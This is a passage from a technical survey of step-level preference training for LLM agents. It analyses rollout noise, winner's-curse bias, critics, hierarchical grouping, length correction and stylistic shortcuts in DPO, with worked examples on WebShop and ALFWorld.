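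Automatic checkers have a similar problem. The model that Bu and colleagues use to check individual actions agrees with human annotators 90.6% of the time. Suppose a developer uses such a checker to find the first wrong step, and ten sound steps come before it. If the checker wrongly rejects each sound step 9.4% of the time, independently of the others, it accepts all ten only 37% of the time. The rest of the time, it rejects a step that a person would have accepted.

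## Deciding which step is better

When the environment scores only the finished attempt, a developer can estimate the value of a single step from rollouts, as IPR does. If $N$ rollouts after step $a$ in state $s$ earn final rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$, the Monte Carlo estimate of the step value is their average:

$$\hat{V}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i.$$

If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise fails, the standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With $p = 0.6$ and $N = 5$ rollouts, it is 0.22, which is larger than many of the differences the developer wants to detect.

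### Five rollouts per step

Suppose one step leads to success 60% of the time and the other 40%, and each gets five rollouts. Let $A$ and $B$ be their numbers of successes. The worse step fails 60% of the time, so $A + (5 - B)$ counts ten independent events that each have probability 0.6. The chance that the better step leads by $d$ successes is therefore

$$P(A - B = d) = \binom{10}{5+d}\, 0.6^{\,5+d}\, 0.4^{\,5-d}.$$

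The better step wins 63% of comparisons, ties 20%, and loses 17%. If the developer drops only the ties, 21% of the remaining pairs have the worse step marked as preferred.

A minimum gap removes many of these errors, but it also removes most of the data:

| Rollouts per step | Smallest gap accepted | Comparisons kept | Kept pairs that are reversed | Rollouts per kept pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 success | 80% | 21% | 13 |
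| 5 | 2 successes | 44% | 13% | 23 |
| 5 | 3 successes | 18% | 7% | 56 |
| 5 | 4 successes | 5% | 3% | 208 |
| 20 | 6 successes | 32% | 0.4% | 126 |

Beyond a certain point, adding rollouts helps more than requiring a larger gap. Twenty rollouts with a gap of six give cleaner pairs than five rollouts with a gap of four, and use fewer rollouts per pair kept. Pooling several steps into one comparison also gets more from the same rollouts.

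The table covers only pairs in which one step is better. Two steps that both succeed half the time still differ by three or more successes in 11% of comparisons, compared with 18% for steps with a real difference. If half of the candidate pairs consist of such equally good steps, 38% of the pairs that pass the filter have an arbitrary preference label.

Besides the size of the gap, a low number of successes can also signal a weak label. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) examines the common rule that a step is correct if any rollout succeeds, and shows that the resulting labels are least reliable when they rest on few successes. A lead of one success to none is therefore weak evidence on a hard task, so it makes sense to also require a minimum value for the chosen step.

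*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) filtered preference pairs for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. It kept a pair only if the chosen side met a minimum answer quality and led the rejected side by a minimum margin, which reduced 39,578 pairs to 15,877. The filter saved training time, but the agent's answers matched the reference exactly in 34.5% of cases with it and 34.7% without it.

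### The best of several estimates

Picking the step with the highest of several noisy estimates tends to select one that was overestimated by chance. If five steps each succeed half the time and each gets five rollouts, the highest of the five estimates averages 0.75 and the lowest 0.25. Pairing the highest with the lowest, as Xie, Goyal and colleagues did in mathematics, would therefore produce an average gap of 0.50 between equally good steps. The gap would be at least three successes in half of such states, compared with 11% for two steps chosen before the rollouts.

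*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces this observation to work by Thrun and Schwartz in 1993 on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly takes the maximum of estimated values. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size. If the program measures $K$ candidates on fresh data, the best-looking one is overstated on average by

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

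where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured values and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. $\kappa_K$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of $K$ exceeds the average, about 1.16 for five candidates with normally distributed values. In the example, no difference is real, so $h^2 = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.22$. The formula gives 0.26, close to the exact 0.25.

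A threshold has a similar effect even with only two candidates. When two steps have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the correctly ordered pairs that pass a minimum gap of three successes show an average gap of 0.66, more than three times the true gap of 0.2. The order of a pair that passes is therefore more reliable than the size of its gap, which is a problem for methods that use the size. Xiong and colleagues suggest using the gap to measure how serious an error is, so that training can correct the worst errors first. Gao and colleagues start training on short groups of steps with large gaps, because they consider these the easiest to tell apart.

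Fresh rollouts from the two selected candidates remove this bias, as they do in tree search. For the five equally good steps, the original winner would then lead by three successes in only about 5% of cases.

### Who finishes the task

A step's rollout score depends on both the step and the policy that finishes the task. A good step therefore gets a low score when the policy is too weak to follow it up, as when the shopping agent got lost after opening the product description.

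A strong finishing policy can instead hide mistakes by correcting them. If the student clicks "black" and the finishing policy never corrects it, the step is worth 0.75, against 1 for "black and blue". If the policy corrects the colour 90% of the time before buying, "black" is worth 0.975. The gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.025, so a threshold of 0.1 would exclude the pair from the data.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found both errors in mathematics. They used 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Each of four models tried to finish every solution eight times from each step, and the first step from which every attempt failed counted as the predicted error. Predictions that came too early were concentrated on problems the model seldom solved by itself. A strong mathematics model's late predictions were concentrated on problems it usually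 solved, where it could repair the mistake. A general model's late predictions were spread more evenly.

They correct for this by dividing a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. This makes labels from weak and strong models more comparable, but it does little for a preference pair, because both steps have the same divisor. If the model succeeds in 30% of attempts from the start, values of 0.30 and 0.15 become 1 and 0.5. The division keeps the steps in the same order and increases the noise along with the gap between them.

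*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from rollouts by seven models with human labels for mathematical steps and found that the rollout labels were right 61–67% of the time. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66%. Accuracy rose to 67–71% when another language model discounted rollouts that succeeded by repairing the step. These labels counted a step as correct if a single rollout succeeded. This is cruder than comparing two steps by their average results, so the percentages do not apply to preference pairs.

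It is also debatable whether a repairable mistake deserves a low score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* distinguishes a step's value, its expected contribution to the final answer, from its correctness. A wrong click that the agent always repairs is incorrect but has a high value. The value is a fair label if the student repairs its mistakes as reliably as the finishing policy does; otherwise, a mistake that will make the student fail the task can get a high score. One remedy in the survey is to keep only labels on which a weak and a strong finishing model agree, which again leaves fewer but cleaner labels.

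A developer can also train a policy specially for finishing tasks. *Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that explore before they buy. An agent that can go back may wander in loops, which makes its rollouts noisier, so the paper trains the finishing policy on successful paths with all backward moves removed. This probably introduces a new bias. Opening a second pair of sneakers to compare prices helps only if the agent can return to the first, and a policy that has learned never to go back will undervalue that step.

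### A check on WebShop

Rollout labels can be checked in WebShop because its scoring formula can be extended to pages before the purchase. Xiong and colleagues used a hand-built extension. A results page gets the score of the best product on it, a product page gets the best score any choice of options could produce, and the order page gets the score of the selected product. In the shopping task, the results for "rain shoes puffy sole" would score 1, and those for "black and blue sneakers" would score 0.5 if the canvas pair is the best match there.

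They then counted how often the rollouts and this function ranked two steps in the same order. The highest agreement was 82%. Llama-2-13B, the model that did best on WebShop after SFT, also gave the most accurate labels for a given number of rollouts. More rollouts improved accuracy, but five did about as well as larger samples.

The pairs in this check needed a lead of 0.35, whereas the WebShop pairs used for training needed only 0.01, so the training labels were probably less accurate than 82%. However, some of the disagreements may come from how the function scores pages rather than from noise. It assumes a shopper who always finds the best product on the page, so a results page with the right sneakers in last place scores 1 even if the finishing policy never scrolls that far.

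Xiong and colleagues also tried to avoid repeated rollouts by training a reward model. They collected 70,000 steps from two student models, estimated their values with rollouts, and trained Llama-2-7B to predict these values from the text. The predictions then replaced the rollouts when building pairs. The table gives the average WebShop reward with ETO, which uses no step labels, and the gain over it from each kind of label, all multiplied by 100:

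| Student | ETO | Gain with the learned reward model | Gain with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 67.4 | +1.5 | +3.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 68.9 | +1.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.2 | +4.4 | +5.8 |

The reward model gave 38% to 76% of the improvement that rollouts gave. It did best with Llama-3-8B, although its training data contained no steps from that model. The test set has only 200 tasks, so a difference of one or two points means little by itself, but rollouts did better for all three students. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the learned estimates are less accurate than those from rollouts. Such a model can average out some noise across similar states, but it also learns any bias in the finishing policy.

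### Critics and rules

Some environments do not allow repeated rollouts. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives the examples of sending an email and deleting a file. Instead of repeating rollouts, it scores a step by how much reinforcement learning has raised the step's probability relative to the reference policy. A more common solution is to ask a language model to judge the step from the text, as Agent Q's critic does when it ranks proposals.

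*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such critics work. Annotators labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at tool-using tasks as correct, neutral or wrong, and two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. The best of 20 critics matched the final human label on 81.6% of steps and located the first error in 65.8% of attempts, though newer models would probably score higher. The critics were too lenient and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often called correct. Whether an exploratory search was useful often becomes clear only later, when the agent uses or ignores what it found.

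A lenient critic that scores each step separately will often approve both candidates, which produces no preference pair. Making it rank the two steps forces a decision, but if both steps are sound, that decision may depend only on wording.

The same annotations show why the final result is a poor substitute for a step label. Depending on the benchmark, 4–14% of the steps in successful attempts were wrong, and 26–64% of those in failed attempts were correct.

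For mathematics, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared scorers trained on labels from humans, critics and rollouts. The scorer trained on human labels was best at finding errors, even though it had the least data, and the one trained on rollout labels was worst. This result favours critics over rollouts when the text contains everything needed to check a step. It is weaker evidence for agents, because a critic that reads only the text lacks facts about the environment, such as which drawer contains a mug.

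Rule-based checkers have no random noise, but an incomplete rule produces the same error every time. The extended WebShop formula would give no credit for reading a product description, because reading it does not change which products the agent can buy. A rule that checks only which tool the agent called, like *PivotRL*'s on SWE-Bench, is too lenient. Rule-based checkers also require someone to know the answer, and the WebShop formula works only because the store has a hidden list of the attributes the shopper wants.

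### A learned scorer in PRO-Step

A rollout that ends with the right answer can contain a bad search along the way, and its success then counts in favour of that search. Kim and colleagues built *PRO-Step* to reduce this error by combining the final outcome with a learned judgment of each step:

1. The student made 31,728 attempts at 2,000 questions. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, read each attempt together with the correct answer. It labelled all 109,664 steps as good or bad and gave a reason for each.
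2. A smaller model with eight billion parameters learned to write the reason and the label without seeing the correct answer.
3. A tree search gave each step the value $V = \bar{Q} + 0.3\,\hat{r}$. Here $\bar{Q}$ is the value from the attempts below that step, and $\hat{r}$ is 1 if the scorer approved the step and 0 if not.
4. Two siblings formed a pair if their values differed by more than 0.01 and they passed the filter on answer quality.

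The scorer's verdicts on later steps also add to $\bar{Q}$ but do not count as visits. A step followed by several approved steps can therefore get a higher value than one that led to a better answer. The filter on answer quality limits the harm this causes.

The share of chosen attempts that were successful but flawed was 19.8% without the scorer and 10.7% with it. The method was designed to reduce this error, but QwQ-32B was both the scorer's teacher model and the source of the judgments in this analysis. Part of the drop may therefore reflect the scorer's agreement with QwQ-32B.

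With the scorer weighted at 0.3, the trained agent answered 34.5% of questions exactly right, averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% without the scorer. A weight of 0.5 gave 31.4%, worse than no scorer, and a weight of 1 gave 33.4%. Kim and colleagues compared these weights on the same five benchmarks as their main result, so the best weight's lead is probably overstated, for the same reason as the best-looking step's lead.

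They also checked QwQ-32B's labels. People agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50 attempts. In a separate sample of about 500 steps, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with 81%, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for steps that consisted of reasoning alone. Such steps made up just 0.5% of the scorer's training data, so the low agreement matters little here, though it would matter a lot for an agent that often spends a whole turn planning without acting.

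A learned scorer typically repeats its teacher's systematic errors, and more samples do not average these out. It can also fail in an unfamiliar domain. Kim and colleagues used two existing scorers, one for mathematics and one for several domains, to pick the best of up to 128 attempts at search questions. The scorers' choices got worse as the number of attempts grew, because both gave high scores to plausible answers that the retrieved documents did not support.

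### Presuming that the expert is right

IPR uses rollouts, but it also presumes that the expert is right, since only the expert's step can become the chosen one. This presumption does much of the work. Take the steps with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 again, with five rollouts each, and suppose that the expert's step is the better one in 90% of states:

| Rule | Comparisons kept | Kept pairs that are reversed |
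|---|---|---|
| Either step can win, by at least 3 successes | 18% | 7% |
| Only the expert's step can win, by at least 3 | 15% | 0.8% |
| Only the expert's step can win, by at least 1 | 59% | 3% |

With a good expert, using the presumption and requiring a lead of one success gives cleaner pairs than requiring a lead of three without the presumption, and more than three times as many. If the expert's step is better in only half of the states, this advantage disappears, and the reversal rates in the last two rows rise to 7% and 21%.

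The presumption typically errs by penalising sound behaviour that demonstrations leave out. Guan and colleagues found that only 0.1% of the actions in human WebShop demonstrations were exploratory, such as opening the next page of results or going back. After IPR training, the share among the agent's own actions was still 0.11%. If the student opens the next page to look for a cheaper item while the expert buys the first suitable one, no IPR pair can favour the student's choice.

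Guan and colleagues therefore preferred the step with the higher estimated value, whether it came from the expert or the student. They also replaced the human demonstrations with exploratory ones from GPT-4o. Their agent earned an average reward of 0.72 on WebShop, compared with 0.70 for IPR. With the usual demonstrations for SFT, it earned only 0.66, so allowing the student's step to be preferred was not enough by itself to outperform IPR.

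The two-way rule also makes a weak finishing policy more harmful. If the policy cannot use the expert's good step, IPR forms no pair, but the two-way rule may train the student to avoid that step. A reasonable compromise is to let the student's step win only if it has a larger lead than the expert's step would need.

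## How much of the continuation is compared

Once a pair has a label, the developer has to decide how much text the loss should cover. Papers use "step-level" for very different amounts. Agentic-DPO compares one action, Agent Q compares one step including its reasoning, and IPR compares everything from the branch point to the end of the attempt.

### From one action to the whole continuation

Let $e_{t-1}$ be the prefix, $r_t$ the reasoning the agent writes at step $t$, $c_t$ its action and $x_t$ the short explanation that Agent Q adds after the action. The three methods train on these log-probabilities, where $a_i$ is a full step with reasoning and action:

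| Method | Log-probability in the loss |
|---|---|
| Agentic-DPO | $\log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid e_{t-1})$ |
| Agent Q | $\log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid e_{t-1}) + \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid e_{t-1}, r_t) + \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid e_{t-1}, r_t, c_t)$ |
| IPR | $\sum_{i=t}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid e_{i-1})$ |

Suppose the results page lists both the 75-dollar pair and the canvas sneakers. The expert opens the 75-dollar pair. The student opens the canvas pair, selects the right colour and buys. These parts of the student's continuation enter the loss as rejected text:

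| Student's continuation | Agentic-DPO | Agent Q | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: "The canvas pair is cheapest" | – | yes | yes |
| Action: open the canvas pair | yes | yes | yes |
| Explanation of the action (Agent Q only) | – | yes | – |
| Product page returned by the store | – | – | – |
| Reasoning and action: click "black and blue" | – | – | yes |
| Reasoning and action: click "Buy" | – | – | yes |

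Only IPR lowers the probability of the click on "black and blue", which was the right colour.

Putta and colleagues include the reasoning at full weight, unlike some earlier work, because it stays in the agent's history and influences later decisions. Including it also helps keep the student's actions consistent with its reasoning. If the student has just written "I will take the canvas pair", it will almost certainly click that pair next, so a loss on the click alone would teach it to reason its way to the canvas pair and then click something else. A loss on the action alone is safer when the agent acts without writing any reasoning.

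### What a longer comparison adds

Comparing single actions isolates the decision at the branch point, but some decisions help only if the agent carries out the next few steps correctly. In an ALFWorld task that needs an apple from the fridge, the expert walks to the fridge, opens it and takes the apple. Suppose the student, once at the fridge, opens it and takes the apple only 40% of the time, and then finishes the task in 90% of those cases. Walking to the fridge then leads to success 36% of the time. If the student's own choice, walking to a cabinet, leads to success 30% of the time, the expert's step will lead by at least three successes in only 7% of comparisons that use five rollouts per step.

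Comparing three steps at once can make the gap much larger with the same number of rollouts. The expert's three steps end with the apple in hand, a state worth 0.90. If the student's three steps end in a state worth 0.25, the same test passes 75% of the time. However, the pair no longer shows which of the three steps mattered. Walking to the cabinet was nearly as good as walking to the fridge, yet the loss treats it like the other rejected steps.

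IPR's continuations are often much longer than three steps. In a 14-step expert trajectory, they average 7.5 steps if every step is a branch point. They also overlap, so the expert's last step is in the chosen continuation at all 14 branch points, while the first step is in only one. IPR therefore trains late steps far more often than early ones, unless most of the pairs come from late branch points.

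The label and the loss in IPR, Xiong and colleagues' method, also cover different steps. The rollouts estimate the value of the first step after the prefix, while the loss also includes every later step of one particular attempt. The final-reward test confirms that this attempt did worse overall, but provides no evidence about its individual later steps.

### Segments of a conversation

*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares different spans on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated conversations in which each character has a private goal, such as getting a good price. GPT-4o finds a turn in a poor conversation where the agent could have done better. The agent then restarts from just before that turn and produces five new conversations. If the best one scores higher than the original, GPT-4o selects the segment that made the difference as the preferred side of the pair. The rejected side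 is a segment with the same number of turns from the original conversation.

The table gives GPT-4o's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how well the trained Llama-3.1-8B agent achieved its goal:

| What the loss covers | Partner: itself | Partner: GPT-4o | Partner: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 |
| First turn that differs | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 |
| Segment | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 |
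| Whole conversation (ETO) | 8.29 | 8.02 | 7.38 |

The single-turn and segment versions use the same pairs, so the difference in their results is fairly good evidence that one turn was too short here. The ranking was the same with a second model, Mistral. ETO's conversations started from scratch, so its scores are less comparable. GPT-4o selected the segments and also rated the results, so its ratings may be biased toward the kind of conversation it had selected.

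Ma and colleagues also have a theoretical reason for equal lengths. They start from Shi and colleagues' version of DPO, which makes the normalising constant $Z$ the same in every state, so each turn's reward contains the same term, $\beta \log Z$. These terms cancel when both sides have the same number of turns, but with six turns on one side and four on the other, $2\beta\log Z$ is left over. Their final loss gives each turn in the segment the same weight, which does not follow directly from this argument. The quantity they start from multiplies the probabilities of all earlier turns, so summing it over a segment should give the first turn more weight than the last.

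### Hierarchical Preference Learning

Gao and colleagues' method, published in October 2025 as Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), applies the same idea to tasks with tools and environments. It cuts each expert trajectory into groups of consecutive steps in one of four ways:

| Rule | How it cuts | Possible result for the shopping task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | three groups of roughly equal length | steps 1–2, step 3, step 4 |
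| Fixed size | three steps per group | steps 1–3, step 4 |
| Uncertainty | a new group starts where the model's entropy is in the top 20% | steps 1–2, steps 3–4, if only the colour is uncertain |
| Sub-tasks | GPT-4o divides the transcript by apparent goal | "find the shoes" (1–2), "choose and buy" (3–4) |

For each expert group, the frozen SFT model generates a rejected group of the same length. It then finishes the task five times from the end of each group, and the average final reward is that group's value. The label and the loss therefore cover the same steps, unlike in IPR.

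Training uses the sum of four losses: SFT, DPO on whole trajectories, DPO on IPR's pairs and DPO on groups. A curriculum controls only the group pairs. It sorts them into three levels of length and three levels of value gap. On ALFWorld, the length boundaries are three and six steps, and the gap boundaries are 0.7 and 0.4. Training then has three phases:

1. Only short groups with large gaps.
2. The same pairs, plus short groups with medium gaps and medium-length groups with large gaps.
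3. All pairs.

In this order, the later pairs are harder and also have noisier labels. ALFWorld's reward is all or nothing, so a gap above 0.7 requires a lead of at least four successes out of five. The pairs most likely to be ranked the wrong way round enter only in the last phase.

The table gives average scores over ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCodeSQL, from three training runs each:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
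|---|---|---|
| IPR | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL, fixed number | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| HPL, fixed size | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| HPL, uncertainty | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| HPL, sub-tasks | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Cutting by sub-task did best with both models, but with the larger one it beat cutting by uncertainty by only 0.35 points, less than the variation between runs. Even arbitrary cuts beat IPR, so much of the gain does not depend on GPT-4o finding meaningful sub-tasks.

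HPL takes more model calls and time than IPR because it uses IPR's pairs as well. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, making the step-level pairs took about 750,000 model calls and just over six hours. The sub-task groups added about 221,000 calls and more than three hours.

### The bias-variance proposition

Gao and colleagues support the group loss with a proposition about its bias (systematic error) and variance (how much it changes from one data sample to another). Let $T$ be the length of a trajectory, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\gamma < 1$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. For any tolerance $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, they choose groups of

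$$k = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}} \right\rceil$$

steps, with $k < T$, and state that

$$\text{Bias}_{\text{group}} \le \min(\text{Bias}_{\text{traj}}, \text{Bias}_{\text{step}}) + \epsilon,$$

$$\text{Var}_{\text{group}} \le \frac{C \log(1/\epsilon)}{T}\,\min(\text{Var}_{\text{traj}}, \text{Var}_{\text{step}}),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $T$. In words, groups of a suitable length add very little bias and, on long tasks, greatly reduce variance.

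The bias result depends on discounting. A group ignores rewards that arrive after it ends, and discounting makes these rewards small. But all three benchmarks give a single reward at the end, for which Gao and colleagues themselves consider $\gamma$ close to 1 appropriate. With their $\beta$ of 0.3, a maximum reward of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives:

| Discount factor | Required group length | Value of a success ten steps later |
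|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 39 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 637 | 0.90 |

The ALFWorld attempts end after at most 30 turns, and those on the other two benchmarks after ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proposition already requires groups longer than any attempt. With a factor of 0.5, the final reward counts for almost nothing at early steps. The proposition therefore provides no useful guarantee for these benchmarks.

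HPL's rollouts continue to the end of the task, so the value it gives a group includes what happens after that group. The proof counts only the rewards inside the group, which would be zero for every group except the last. It therefore applies to a different way of valuing groups from the one HPL uses.

The variance argument is flawed too, because it treats groups from one trajectory as independent. The groups share a task, so a task that is unusually hard for the student affects all of them, and each later prefix contains the earlier groups.

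The proof also doesn't establish an advantage over step-level pairs. A 12-step trajectory gives one trajectory pair, four groups of three steps, or 12 step-level pairs. The step-level pairs overlap heavily, but the paper's bound on their variance still falls in proportion to $1/T$, as the group variance does, so the claimed extra factor of $1/T$ over step-level training doesn't follow. Overlap could still make step-level training noisier in practice, since the constant in that bound is 181 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

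The proposition does not include the number of rollouts per group, even though noisy rollouts were a main argument for using groups. The apple example is a better argument for groups because it depends on larger value gaps and does not require discounting or independence.

### Removing parts of HPL

Gao and colleagues removed each of the three DPO losses from the 7B model in turn. Every removal lowered performance, and removing the group loss lowered it the most on all benchmarks.

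This supports adding group pairs, but it is weaker evidence that groups are the best span. Removing the group loss also removes the curriculum, which applies only to groups. The comparison also has no loss that covers only one step. HPL's "step-level" loss is the one from IPR, which runs to the end of the attempt. Groups are therefore usually the shortest span in the experiment, although the paper presents them as the intermediate one.

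A separate test of the curriculum shows how much it contributes:

| Training schedule for group pairs | 1.5B average | 7B average |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the start | 57.6 | 65.3 |
| Sorted by length only | 57.5 | 66.7 |
| Sorted by gap only | 58.3 | 66.9 |
| Sorted by both | 58.7 | 67.8 |

For the 7B model, the full curriculum added 2.5 points, more than the 1.5-point lead over IPR that the method had without a curriculum. Differences of about one point between schedules could easily be due to chance. The full curriculum also includes the short pairs with large gaps in all three phases, so some of its benefit may come from repeating the pairs with the most reliable labels.

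### Training only the first turns after a fork

Another option is to label a pair by how both branches end but train on only their first few turns, as Chen and colleagues do with the mask in SelSkill. With a window of one turn, the loss covers only the decision to call or skip the skill. With a window of three turns, it also covers the agent's first use of what the skill returned.

They tested three windows on ALFWorld after one round of training:

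| Turns in the loss | Success | Skill calls per game | Calls that ran correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7% | 0.80 | 91.2% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 0.66 | 94.1% |
| All | 82.0% | 0.72 | 92.6% |

If the test set has 128 games, the agent trained with a three-turn window won one more game than the agent trained with the full continuation and four more than the agent trained with a single turn. All three agents also trained on pairs of complete trajectories, which reduces the effect of window length. The result is consistent with a short window being enough, but it does not show that three turns is better than the alternatives.

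Chen and colleagues also found that the largest gradients from the forked pairs clustered around the skill call, while those from whole-trajectory pairs were more spread out. At least part of this difference comes from the mask, which sets the gradient to zero outside the first three turns.

Masking later steps keeps their mistakes out of the loss, but it doesn't correct a preference label that depends on those mistakes. If an agent skips a skill for good reason and then drops a tomato ten turns later, the skip may still be labeled as rejected. All of the training signal then discourages the skip instead of the drop.

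A gradual alternative is to apply Shi and colleagues' discount from the branch point onwards. With four steps and $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights are 1, 0.47, 0.20 and 0.07. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 leaves only the first step. Strong discounting also reduces the effect of unequal lengths, since the second step's weight is 0.47 in a four-step continuation and 0.50 in an eight-step one.

### Correcting for length

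Length affects the DPO margin because DPO sums log ratios over each continuation. Suppose the chosen continuation has four steps, the rejected one has twelve, and training lowers the log-probability of every step by 0.05. The total falls by 0.20 for the chosen continuation and 0.60 for the rejected one, so the margin rises by $0.4\beta$ even though the model is no better at choosing between the actions at the fork. Using equal numbers of steps, as HPL and SDPO do, removes this effect only if the steps also contain similar amounts of text.

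Padding the shorter trajectory in a pair can teach the agent to prefer the padding. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, trained a phone agent to follow a user's attitude to privacy. A cautious user might want extra steps, such as refusing a permission or logging out, so the two trajectories in a pair often differ in length. The researchers inserted "no action" placeholders to line up the steps and compared them position by position. To keep the agent from learning to prefer placeholders, they removed every position where the chosen trajectory had one.

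This gate raised a score for following the user's preference from 31.9 to 35.5, and from 38.9 to 46.2 when the loss also gave more weight to privacy-related steps. These gains come partly from repairing a problem that the padding created, because ordinary DPO can compare sequences of different lengths without placeholders. The gate is also one-sided, since the agent can learn that logging out is better than doing nothing but never the reverse, which a user who values convenience may want.

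Single actions differ in length too. In τ-bench, a tool call may take 25 tokens and a reply to the customer 100. Chen and Yuille therefore replace DPO's constant $\beta$ in Agentic-DPO with

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a^+|, |a^-|)}},$$

where $|a^+|$ and $|a^-|$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected actions, and $\beta = 0.008$. Suppose the two sides of each pair have equal length and their log ratios differ by 0.1 per token:

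| Tokens per action | Total difference | $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ | Margin without scaling | Margin with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.0016 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.080 | 0.008 |

Without scaling, the longer pair's margin is four times the shorter pair's. Dividing by the square root of the length makes it twice as large, and dividing by the full length would make the two margins equal.

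The scaling corrects for differences in length between pairs, but not between the two actions in a pair. If the chosen action has 25 tokens and the rejected one 100, both get the coefficient 0.0008, and an equal drop in log-probability on every token still favours the shorter action. Chen and Yuille's ablations do not vary the scaling, so its contribution to Agentic-DPO's results is unknown.

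## Unintended differences between chosen and rejected steps

A chosen step can differ from a rejected one in much more than length. The two may have different authors, formatting or ways of explaining an action, and DPO does not separate these differences from the quality of the decision. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived what the loss rewards when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the loss is

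$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO implicitly treats $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward of a response. This ratio measures how much more often the response appears among chosen responses than among rejected ones. It measures quality if the two groups differ only in quality, but if GPT-4 writes every chosen step and a small student model writes every rejected one, it also measures how much a step sounds like GPT-4.

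### A pair that style alone can solve

Take the product page in the shopping task. The expert begins its step with "Reviewing the page." and clicks "black and blue". The student begins with "Okay, next." and clicks "black". Suppose that neither opening makes either click more likely, and that training changes only the openings:

| Part of the step | Reference policy | Model in training | Log ratio |
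|---|---|---|---|
| "Reviewing the page." (chosen) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.792 |
| Click "black and blue" (chosen) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "Okay, next." (rejected) | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.693 |
| Click "black" (rejected) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The log ratios of the two steps differ by 2.485, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.577. This is lower than the 0.648 in the first worked example, even though the model had become much better at choosing the colour there and here it clicks "black" as often as before.

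Copying an opening is harmless in itself, but it lowers the loss without improving the model's choice of click, which leaves less gradient for learning the click. The weight on this pair's gradient has already dropped from 0.50 to 0.44.

An opening is useful to the model only if it marks the chosen step throughout the data. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a simple measure of this. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses that have some feature and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. A rule that looks only at this feature, and guesses when it does not distinguish the two responses, identifies the chosen one with probability

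$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the expert uses its opening in 90% of steps and the student uses the same opening in 10%, the opening predicts the label 90% of the time. Now suppose the expert clicks the right colour 90% of the time and the student 50%. The click predicts the label only 70% of the time. If opening and click are independent for each author, Pan and colleagues' formula gives these implicit rewards:

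| Step | From the click | From the opening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right colour, expert's opening | 0.59 | 2.20 | 2.79 |
| Wrong colour, expert's opening | −1.61 | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| Right colour, any other opening | 0.59 | −2.20 | −1.61 |
| Wrong colour, any other opening | −1.61 | −2.20 | −3.81 |

At the optimum of training, the wrong click in the expert's style gets a higher reward than the right click in another style. Training normally stops well before this point, but moving the model toward it is still a problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same danger across machine learning: once a network has found a predictive feature, its decisions may depend entirely on that feature, even if it is an accident of the dataset.

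### Where the cues come from

The likely cues depend on how the developer obtained the rejected step and who wrote the chosen one:

| Source of the rejected step | Usual source of the chosen step | Cues to look for |
|---|---|---|
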